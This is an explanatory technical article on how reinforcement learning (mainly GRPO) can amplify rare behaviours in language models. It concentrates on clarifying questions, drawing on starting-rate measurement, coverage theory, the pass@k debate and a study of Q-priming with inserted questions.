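# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models: Whether Models Discover Useful Conversational Strategies Without Injected Examples

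## How reinforcement learning trains a conversational model, and why models rarely ask questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate sample replies. Its main limitation in conversation is that it can reinforce only what the model actually does, and a chat model may almost never try a strategy that would help the user. Exploration means trying such strategies anyway, so that they can be rated. Among conversational strategies, researchers have paid the most attention to clarifying questions, which ask for missing information before the model answers.

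### One request, seen as a decision problem

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) use the request "recommend a laptop" to illustrate what they call detail absence, where the goal is clear but the budget and intended use are missing. In their other category, intent ambiguity, the goal is unclear, as in "Help me work on this text", which could mean translating or summarising it. A chatbot asked to recommend a laptop can name one immediately, list several for different kinds of buyer, or ask what the laptop is for.

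A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the conversation so far, and its reply is a sample from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution is called the *policy*. For example, a policy might open with a question 2% of the time and with a recommendation the other 98%. A *rollout* is one complete sampled conversation, from the request to the final recommendation. During training, the user's turns usually come from a *user simulator*, which is a second model or a script.

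Developers have two main ways to change the policy. *Supervised finetuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example texts, so if the examples contain questions, the model's replies will too. Reinforcement learning can work without examples, but it needs a reward, a number that measures how well the rollout went. An *outcome reward* depends only on the end of the conversation. For example, it might be 1 if the recommended laptop suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't identify which turn was responsible for the result, and determining that is the problem of *credit assignment*.

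Conversation is harder than an exam question because the user knows things that the model does not. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, model this as a partially observable decision process. At turn *t* the state is a pair, *s* = (*c*, *k*), where *c* is the transcript so far and *k* is what the other party privately knows. The model observes only *c*. Its action is its next utterance, and the other party's reply, which depends on both *c* and *k*, extends the transcript. In the paper, a student model talks to a teacher who holds the solution to a maths problem, but the same setup describes the laptop buyer, whose *k* might be "under $900, for video editing, light enough to carry". If the model recommends a laptop right away, it risks missing these requirements. Asking about them first takes a turn, but the answer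 can add part of *k* to *c*.

### What the algorithm learns from a group of attempts

Many of the experiments on this subject use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of *G* rollouts, collects their rewards, and gives rollout *k* the *advantage*

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

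Suppose the group has eight rollouts of the laptop request. In seven, the model immediately recommends a laptop that doesn't fit the user's needs. In the other, it asks about budget and use, then recommends one that does. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the rollout with the question gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. The update therefore raises the probability of everything the model said in the successful conversation, including the question.

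Now suppose that all eight recommend immediately and miss. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as Zhang and colleagues do in their own variant of the method. All eight advantages are then exactly zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from this group. The same happens whenever all the rewards in a group are equal, including when all eight succeed.

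Now suppose all eight rollouts recommend a laptop immediately, and two happen to guess right. The rewards differ, with those two getting about +1.73 and the rest about −0.58, so the policy learns which laptop to guess. Training can't show whether asking a question would have done better, because no rollout included one.

The exploration problem is that the algorithm cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy never samples. The probability of asking a question can still change indirectly. Making a failed answer less likely makes all other responses slightly more likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, rewarding a question on one prompt may make questions more likely on another. But neither effect is specific to the missing behaviour. How rare a behaviour can be and still get reinforced depends on the size of the groups and the number of prompts.

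### Inventing, amplifying, timing

When researchers write that a model "discovered" a strategy in training, they may mean any of three things. The most ambitious is *invention*, where the policy learns to produce a move that it had effectively no tendency to produce before. *Amplification* is more modest, and means that training makes a rare move common. *Timing* means learning when to use a move. For example, a model may already ask questions fluently and often but still have to learn which requests call for one.

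Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that asked questions on about 2% of incomplete requests. They added an instruction saying it could ask the user questions, one at a time, when it thought this necessary. The rate rose to between 38% and 47%, depending on how much information was missing, so the model did not need to discover how to ask. But the instruction did almost nothing to improve when it asked, since the rate on requests with nothing missing also rose, from 1.6% to 42.8%.

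In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.4. When they told the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on a set of ambiguous factual questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But across their three benchmarks, questions that it had already asked or the user had already settled rose from nearly none to about one per conversation, and so did a weighted count of irrelevant questions.

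Reinforcement learning would have to make the model ask clarifying questions more often and teach it when to ask them, but it would hardly have to invent the behavior. The increase in frequency has to come first, because the model cannot learn when a question helps until it asks some.

### How often current models ask

Estimates of how often users leave out essential information depend on what counts as essential. Zhang and colleagues found it missing from over half of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues counted only queries that are difficult to answer well without the missing facts. By this stricter standard, about 23% of 600 queries from a public collection lacked essential information.

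To measure how models respond to vague requests, Zhang and colleagues took 250 complete requests from real users and wrote two vaguer versions of each. The first made the user's goal unclear but kept the details. The second also removed most of the details, leaving a short phrase about the topic. They then gave the requests to seven models instructed only to be helpful assistants. Every model asked questions on fewer than 11% of the requests in each version, and the larger models had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones.

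Two features of the test may make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A reply that answers and then ends with an optional question counts as an answer. Also, the two human annotators who judged that at least 96% of the damaged requests warranted a question could see the complete requests, which made the omissions easy to spot. Neither feature comes close to explaining rates of 1 or 2%.

Results are a little higher for models working as agents, with tools and longer tasks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, context or constraints from 48 computer tasks, or made them vague, and recorded whether five recent models asked about them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to questions for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports.

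| Model | Setting | Share of incomplete requests on which it asked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 0.8–1.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 1.2–1.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Chat | 1.6–2.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-oss-120B | Chat | 2.0–3.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chat | 2.4–3.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat | 8.4–8.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
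| GPT-5.4 | Chat | 1.6–10.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DR Tulu-8B | Research reports, most detail removed | 0.2–1.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Research reports, most detail removed | 0.5–2.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Research reports, most detail removed | 12.6–18.1% | Wen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Computer tasks | 6.8% | Huang and colleagues |
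| GPT-5.6 Sol | Computer tasks | 13.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Computer tasks | 15.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Computer tasks | 15.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computer tasks | 18.2% | Huang and colleagues |

The rates behind these averages vary widely. In the computer tasks, the models asked on 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing but on only 4.9% when the constraints were missing. The surrounding software mattered even more. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses, which are programs that manage its context and tools. With the same weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked on 47.3% of incomplete tasks in one harness and 3.0% in another. Because the rate depends on both the model and its setting, a figure from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide to the starting rate in a new training run.

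There is good evidence that the newest models can find out what a user wants by asking questions, but little evidence about how often they choose to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents question a simulated client about an incomplete request, then tested how well they understood what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. But the instructions required the agents to clarify the critical details, so these scores don't show how often the same models would ask unprompted.

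### Why models answer too early

OpenAI's guidance encourages its models to ask questions but does not specify how often. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says they should ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" when an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals. It gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and wrongly deletes all the files. In its account of the document, OpenAI adds that models should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details", and that users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

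The usual explanation for the low rates is that training has rewarded other kinds of replies. Herlihy and colleagues gave this explanation in 2024, after finding that GPT-4 mostly answered directly or hedged with a long list of options, even when a request lacked essential information. Chat models learn much of their conversational style from human annotators who rate replies. These annotators typically see one reply at a time, so they don't see the benefit of a question, which appears only in the next reply.

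For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of laptop buyer and a guess suits one of them. When annotators rate only the single reply, a guess scores 0.25 on average and a question scores 0, because it recommends nothing. If they rate the whole conversation instead, the question scores 1 because it leads to a laptop that fits, minus a penalty for the extra turn the user has to take. A reply that lists four laptops scores higher than either when only the reply is rated, which is consistent with GPT-4's tendency to hedge. Herlihy and colleagues also suspect that annotators misjudge what real users want and prefer longer replies than users do.

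They offered this as a conjecture, and the evidence since then has been mostly indirect. If models answered early because they could not ask, larger models should ask more and a one-line instruction should have little effect, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to notice that a question is ambiguous. They gave a thousand factual questions to ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but none asked about more than roughly 5% when told to answer. Most also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80% figure overstates how well they recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie also attribute the lack of questions to the reward, but they did not test this by varying it.

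DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two agents trained specially for deep research, asked questions far less often than GPT-5.4 did. Wen and colleagues note that such agents typically train on fully specified questions, which may explain the difference, but so may the two models' much smaller size. Cook and colleagues suspect that single-turn training may even erode conversational abilities that the base model already had, and cite a 2023 paper by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, *Grounding or guesswork?*, in support. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on single replies and one on whole conversations, and count the questions each asks. None of the studies by Herlihy, Zhang, Wen, or Su and Cardie included this test.

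It is also possible that answering first is often reasonable. In the experiments of Dutta and colleagues the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption, and GPT-5.4 ended up about as accurate whether or not it had instructions to ask: 63.5% without and 59.8% with them on factual questions, 69.5% and 70.1% on charts. Where a correction costs the user one sentence, a guess is a tolerable way of finding out what they want. The argument loses its force once the model acts on the world before anyone can object. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out of a task, the agents finished 77.5% of the runs, and every one of the finished runs broke a rule that the user would have wanted kept. (To be fair to the agents, an unstated rule gives them little reason to ask.)

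If the single-reply explanation is right, the natural remedy is to reward whole conversations. This makes questions worth asking, but the model can only learn that from rollouts that contain questions. If a policy asks questions on 2% of requests, most groups of eight rollouts will contain only direct answers, however high the reward for asking. Cook and colleagues rewarded whole conversations, but without example questions beforehand, their model "only slowly discovers" asking as a useful strategy.

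## Estimating whether training will find a rare behaviour

Whether and how quickly training finds a behaviour, such as asking questions, depends heavily on how often the starting model already shows it. A developer can measure that frequency before paying for training.

### Measuring the starting rate

To measure how often the starting model asks clarifying questions, the developer samples conversations from it, labels each model turn as a clarifying question or not, and calculates the share of conversations that contain one. The system prompt, tools, user simulator and mix of requests should match the planned training run, since Huang and colleagues found that the surrounding software alone can change the rate more than tenfold.

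Developers should also measure the rate at the sampling temperature used in training. A lower temperature makes sampling favour the likelier continuations more strongly, and tests often use a lower temperature than training does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1.0 in its own training runs and 0.6 in its tests. Suppose a model decides between asking and answering with its first word, and asks 2% of the time at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.6 divides the log-odds by 0.6, which lowers them from −3.89 to −6.49 and the rate to 0.15%. A developer who measured at 0.6 would underestimate the rate by a factor of 13.

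Labelling errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a model asks a question on 0.1% of turns and an automatic labeller wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven flagged turns are mistakes. Someone should therefore read all the flagged turns, which are few enough to check by hand, and a sample of the rest.

The count then needs an interval. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, use a standard formula for success rates on maths problems that works equally well here. If every value of the rate *p* is equally likely beforehand, then after *m* questions in *n* conversations

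$$p \mid m, n \sim \text{Beta}(m+1,\; n-m+1)$$

and the middle 95% of this distribution is the interval. For example, the 2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Qwen3.5-27B amounts to five questions in 250 requests, which gives an interval from 0.9% to 4.6%. If the model had asked none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. As a rule of thumb, zero in *n* rules out rates above about 3/*n*, so it takes some 3,000 conversations without a question to show that a model asks less than once in a thousand.

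The formula assumes independent conversations. A hundred samples of the same request give little information about other requests, so it is better to sample many requests a few times each. A second pass can then measure how the rate varies between requests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts maths problems by the attempt on which a model first succeeds, averaged over three runs of up to 256 attempts. Sorting requests by the first attempt that contains a question would show whether an average of 1% comes from a rate of 1% on every request or from 20% on one request in twenty and none on the rest.

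### From a starting rate to a learning time

If the model asks a question in each rollout with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one question with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 8, that probability is 7.7%, so roughly twelve groups in thirteen contain no question.

A behaviour that is rare in any one group can still appear often in training, because each update draws on many groups. Yue and colleagues used 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per update, so a behaviour with a rate of one in a thousand would turn up about once per update. A rollout that is the only success in its group also gets extra weight. Its advantage in a group of *G* is √(*G* − 1), which is the +2.65 of the laptop example in a group of eight and +7.94 in a group of 64. This all assumes that the question leads to a better result; questions that earn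 no credit are a separate problem.

A small model shows how the learning time depends on the starting rate. Suppose the policy has two actions, asking and answering, and one adjustable score θ, with

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

Let asking earn *D* more reward on average than answering. The expected reward is then a constant plus *Dp*, and its slope with respect to θ is *Dp*(1 − *p*). Gradient training moves θ at a speed proportional to that slope. Choosing the unit of time so that the constant of proportionality is 1,

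$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor *p* appears twice for two different reasons. The policy seldom takes a rare action, so that action contributes little to the average update. And when *p* is close to zero, even a sizeable change in the score barely changes the probability. Integrating from a starting rate *p*₀ to one half gives

$$t = \frac{1}{D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} - 2\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

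which is about 108/*D* from 1% and 6.5/*D* from 20%, or 17 times less. The unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios mean anything. For small starting rates the time is close to 1/(*p*₀*D*), so halving the rate roughly doubles the wait.

| Starting rate | Chance of a question in a group of 8 | Chance in a group of 64 | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,013/*D* |
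| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 108/*D* |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 57/*D* |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 25/*D* |
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | 6.5/*D* |

The model leaves out several factors, which don't all shift its estimate in the same direction. It uses the average update, whereas a real run trains on one or two questions at a time. When the behaviour is very rare, a few unlucky questions or a side effect of training on something else can eliminate it before it has succeeded once.

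It also ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. In the extreme case where asking always succeeds and answering always fails, the speed with very large groups becomes [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2), and starting from 1% takes only 6.6 times as long as starting from 20%. With groups of eight the ratio is about 13, because at low rates nearly every informative group contains just one response that asks a question, so the normalisation multiplies the speed by a nearly constant factor.

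The model's most serious omission is probably that it treats all questions as equally good. Suppose a direct answer earns 0.25 on average, a useful question earns 0.9, a pointless one earns 0.1, and one question in ten is useful. Questions then earn 0.18 on average, so *D* is negative and training starts by discouraging all questions, even though useful ones earn far more than direct answers. A developer who finds a starting rate of 2% should therefore also check how many of those questions were useful.

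Variation between requests has the opposite effect. Because the speed depends on *p*², a rate of 20% on one request in twenty produces about 13 times as much initial progress as a rate of 1% on all of them. Whether that progress reaches the other requests depends on how well the behaviour generalises.

### What happened when researchers varied the starting rate

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the dependence directly. In their main task, which was artificial, the model earned a reward only if it produced one particular film quotation. They measured each model's starting rate on 10,000 samples, then trained it. They also made copies with a higher starting rate by using SFT on the quotation. In a second task, the model had to solve one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

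| Task | Starting model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B after SFT | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Maths problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% |
| Maths problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT | 26.6% | 85.9% |

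On the quotation task, the four models without SFT finished in the order of their starting rates, as the two-action model predicts. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 updates and then learned quickly, matching the shape of the curve the equation produces. The model that started at 0.48% rose to 10%, although Clay and colleagues describe it as having failed entirely. By the formula, it would need about six times as long as the model that started at 3.52%, so training may have ended too early.

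The maths result is a reason not to infer a threshold from these numbers. In maths, a starting rate of 3.92% rose to 10.2%, while on the quotation a slightly lower rate rose to 99.9%. Part of the difference could be measurement error, since 3.92% is five successes in 128 samples and the interval runs from 1.7% to 8.8%. Another possible reason is that every successful quotation reinforces the same words, while correct solutions can differ and so reinforce different things. Clarifying questions are probably in between, since "What's your budget?" suits many requests but a good question about a legal document has to be specific to it.

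When the starting rate is truly zero, a reward for the final result alone has nothing to reinforce. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) saw this on a graph-search task that their starting model could not solve, but the model began to learn once they mixed in easier versions of the task. Clay and colleagues likewise got the maths model to 92.2% by giving partial credit for intermediate steps.

### Coverage, the theory behind the starting rate

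Theorists call the general condition *coverage*. Roughly, a starting model covers a task if it gives good replies enough probability for sampling to find them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

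where π_ref is the starting policy and π* is the best policy after a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the start. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy favours any reply more than the starting model does. If the best policy gives a certain question 90% of the time and the starting model 2%, the factor for that reply is 45. Informally, it is the number of replies one has to draw before a good one turns up by chance.

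Their main lower bound says that any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

samples from the model, where *R*max is the largest possible reward. The second term is there because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the start, which leaves less to search for.

The bound concerns computation. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out novel replies can succeed with few reward evaluations even when coverage is poor, but it still needs the computation to search for them. Online DPO, which like GRPO learns from whatever the policy samples, needs many reward evaluations in addition to the computation. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step can rely on coverage of single steps instead of whole sequences. Their proofs use a simplified class of policies,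 equivalent to a language model with all but its last layer frozen, so they explain the pattern but don't let us predict when a particular run will succeed.

A worst-case ratio is also very strict, since one badly covered reply can make it enormous. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace it with a *coverage profile*, the share of good replies that the model makes at least *N* times too rare. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when you draw *N* replies and keep the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

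Nobody can compute the profile in general, because it depends on the unknown distribution of good replies. Counting questions is a crude substitute, but it is better than measuring how well the model predicts text in general. In an experiment on graph problems, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that prediction could keep improving during training while coverage got worse.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

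If coverage is necessary, reinforcement learning may never teach anything that the starting model could not already do. Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2025. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, on maths, code and visual problems. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

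They concluded that training had made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but had also made them lose some rare ones. Two checks support this. Hand inspection showed that most of the starting models' rare successes included sound reasoning, so they were not just lucky guesses. The starting model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model finetuned on solutions from a stronger model beat its starting model at every *k*.

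This is less discouraging for clarifying questions. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, and one that occurs in 2% has a 99.4% chance. By the standard of pass@256, a chat model that asks clarifying questions on 1 or 2% of requests can already ask them. The dispute is about whether reinforcement learning can produce new behaviours, and both sides accept that it can amplify existing ones.

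One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs were too short, which was the idea behind ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles the two positions by proposing that early training narrows what the model can do and prolonged training widens it. But more training is not enough by itself. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

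They have a different explanation for the falling curves. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so further training there can't raise the score and may lower it by making the model's attempts more alike. Underneath the overall decline, they found problems that the starting model had failed 256 times and the trained model could solve, outnumbered by problems that it had lost. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. (They did not subtract the group average from the rewards, so a group of failures still pushed the model away from what it had tried.)

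Sampling more rollouts per prompt may also help. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, used 64, and pass@k improved across a wide range of *k*. They credit the larger number of rollouts and a different starting model. The starting model may have mattered more, since Yue and colleagues saw only a slight gain when they increased rollouts from 8 to 32.

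Still, the original finding has held up for ordinary training on maths. Cai and colleagues trained five models, and average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) also found that plain GRPO did worse than the starting model at large *k*, and that a bonus for unusual replies prevented this. When Cai and colleagues added a few worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the starting models. This is evidence that seeding helps, at least in mathematics.

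Evidence from tasks with several turns, which are closer to conversation, is more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the starting model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the starting model had solved. They interpret this as a real expansion of what the model can do, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. Their comparison with SFT on the same 200 training questions is more convincing: reinforcement learning solved nine questions that SFT missed, and missed one that SFT solved.

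A maze experiment is a clearer example of a model learning something new. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved mazes with two or more turns before training, even in 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

The broadest evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Across four interactive benchmarks, the trained models kept their lead over the starting models as the number of attempts grew. In terminal tasks, the starting model assigned the trained model's single actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But over the trained model's whole successful runs, the trained model's log-likelihood was about 228 higher than the starting model's. On the starting model's own successful runs, the gap was 26. Some of the larger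 gap may reflect wording, because the calculation includes the model's written reasoning. Still, a long sequence of individually plausible steps can easily be too rare for sampling ever to find.

Their results are less encouraging for clarifying questions, which usually come at the start. The trained models had little or no advantage early in a run, and made better choices than the starting model mainly after mistakes. In a coding task, they chose better in 67.3% of states that followed a mistake, compared with 46.8% of ordinary states. When the limit on turns was tight, their advantage shrank, and sometimes they did worse than the starting model. But none of these tasks had a user with private information, so the model had no particular reason to begin by asking questions.

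The limit that Yue and colleagues describe hardly matters for a single clarifying question, where the starting rate mainly determines how long the developer has to wait. It matters much more for strategies that take several turns. Suppose a tutor should find out what a student has misunderstood, hold back the answer and then set a similar problem, and the starting model makes each move 10% of the time when it is called for. The whole sequence appears in one conversation in a thousand, and this is the starting rate to measure if the reward comes only when all three moves are present.

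## Question-asking with and without injected examples: the direct comparison

Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested directly whether injected examples help a model learn to ask questions. They trained two copies of one model with SFT on sample conversations and then reinforcement learning, but inserted questions into the sample conversations for only one copy. The test was part of a larger study of *social meta-learning*, a term from psychology for how children learn to learn from other people. The researchers use it to mean a training method that turns ordinary problems into conversations with a teacher.

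### Solving a problem with a teacher's help

The student is the model being trained. The teacher's privileged information is the solution to a maths problem or, in programming, the results of running test cases. The teacher therefore doesn't have to be better at maths than the student, and a frozen copy of the student can be used. A stronger teacher made little difference during training but helped at test time.

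The teacher starts by giving the student a problem. If the student solves it, the conversation ends with a reward. If not, the teacher offers guidance and the student tries again, up to four turns in training. A student that still hasn't solved the problem gets no reward. Because the reward depends only on the outcome, the student can guess, think aloud or ask for help along the way.

For the main runs, Cook and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 500 for testing. They used GRPO with groups of eight conversations per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A solution on the first turn was worth 1, and its value was multiplied by 0.7 for each later turn, falling to 0.34 on the fourth. Each run went through the problems once, for a total of 16,000 conversations, and they repeated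 it with three random seeds.

The exercise would be pointless if the teacher gave the solution away. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same method, and its automatic checks flagged a leaked solution in 0.3% of cases on average with Gemini and GPT models. The rate may be somewhat higher for small open models like Gemma. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) found leaks in up to 5% of the teachers' replies in similar conversations between open models, without any training.

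### What the model learned without inserted questions

Most of the study's results come from training without inserted questions. Cook and colleagues compared conversational training with single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each problem in a single turn without a teacher. They gave one single-turn version groups of 32 attempts to even out the computation. It did about as well as the conversational version on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation went on. The conversational version learned to use feedback in tests of up to ten turns, longer than any conversation it had trained on. SFT on the starting model's own successful conversations helped much less than reinforcement learning did. The ability to use feedback also carried over between maths and programming, in both directions.

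More surprisingly, it carried over to problems with missing information, although the model had trained only on complete ones. The Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, by Philippe Laban and colleagues, splits complete problems into pieces. A simulated user reveals one piece per turn, and the conversation ends when the model solves the problem or fails after receiving all the pieces.

| Training on Omni-MATH | Maths, complete | Maths, split | Code, complete | Code, split |
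|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Single-turn SFT | 92.5 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 51.6 |
| Conversational SFT | 93.2 | 67.1 | 75.8 | 53.0 |
| Conversational reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 69.9 | 76.2 | 54.8 |

Conversational reinforcement learning raised the score on split maths problems by 7.2 points, compared with 1.0 for single-turn reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals for the trained models range from ±1 to ±3 points. The model still scored 24 points lower on split problems than on complete ones, compared with 29 points lower before training.

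The gain may have little to do with asking questions. Klissarov and colleagues describe a hard maths problem on which Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after two detailed corrections. With conversational training, it revised its approach after each correction and found the solution. A model that makes better use of new information will do better on split problems whether or not it asks questions.

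The trained Gemini model also improved on tasks that call for questions more directly. Its score rose from 91.75 to 95.50 on Twenty Questions and from 29.32 to 32.50 on Eliciting User Preferences. Single-turn training left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second to 27.40. Both gains are small and reported without error margins. Twenty Questions also requires the player to ask questions, so a higher score there reflects better questions or better use of the answers, and doesn't measure how readily the model asks when it has a choice.

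### How Q-priming inserts questions

Conversational training does not particularly encourage questions, so Cook and colleagues added a preliminary SFT stage that they call *Q-priming*. (They took the idea from Gandhi and colleagues, who had found that models with certain reasoning habits gain more from later training.) To make the examples, they let the student and teacher talk as usual and check each student turn. A correct turn stays as it is. They replace a wrong one with a question, with probability

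$$P_Q(t) = 0.75^{\,t}\;\mathbb{I}[R(s_t,a_t)=0]$$

where *t* is the number of the turn and the second factor is 1 if the turn is wrong and 0 otherwise.

The student model writes the question itself, after seeing its own attempt and the teacher's private information. Suppose the problem asks for the number of ways to seat five people around a round table, and the student answers 120 when the correct answer is 24. Seeing both numbers, the student can tell that its answer is five times too large and might write, "Am I counting each rotation of the table as a new arrangement?" This question replaces the wrong answer in the transcript, and the teacher responds to it. During SFT, the student learns to produce the question from the conversation alone, without seeing the correct answer.

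| Turn | Chance of replacing a wrong reply with a question | Chance of no inserted question so far, if every reply was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 42% | 6% |
| 4 | 32% | 4% |

A conversation in which the student is wrong four times would contain about two inserted questions on average. Because the probabilities fall, most of them would come near the start, where Cook and colleagues wanted the model to explore.

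If the student solves a quarter of the problems at its first attempt, about 56% of the conversations will open with a question, which is a very high rate for a chat model. A policy that copied these examples would avoid the long delay that the two-action model predicts for a starting rate of 1%. It might also learn when to ask, because the questions are inserted only where the student was about to be wrong. The student can't see this directly, but it can learn which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong.

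### What priming changed

Both copies of the model went through SFT on conversations before reinforcement learning, so they did not simply differ in how much training they had. The primed copy learned to ask questions during SFT and kept asking them throughout reinforcement learning. The unprimed copy discovered question-asking only slowly. The primed copy also solved more of the test problems over the course of a conversation.

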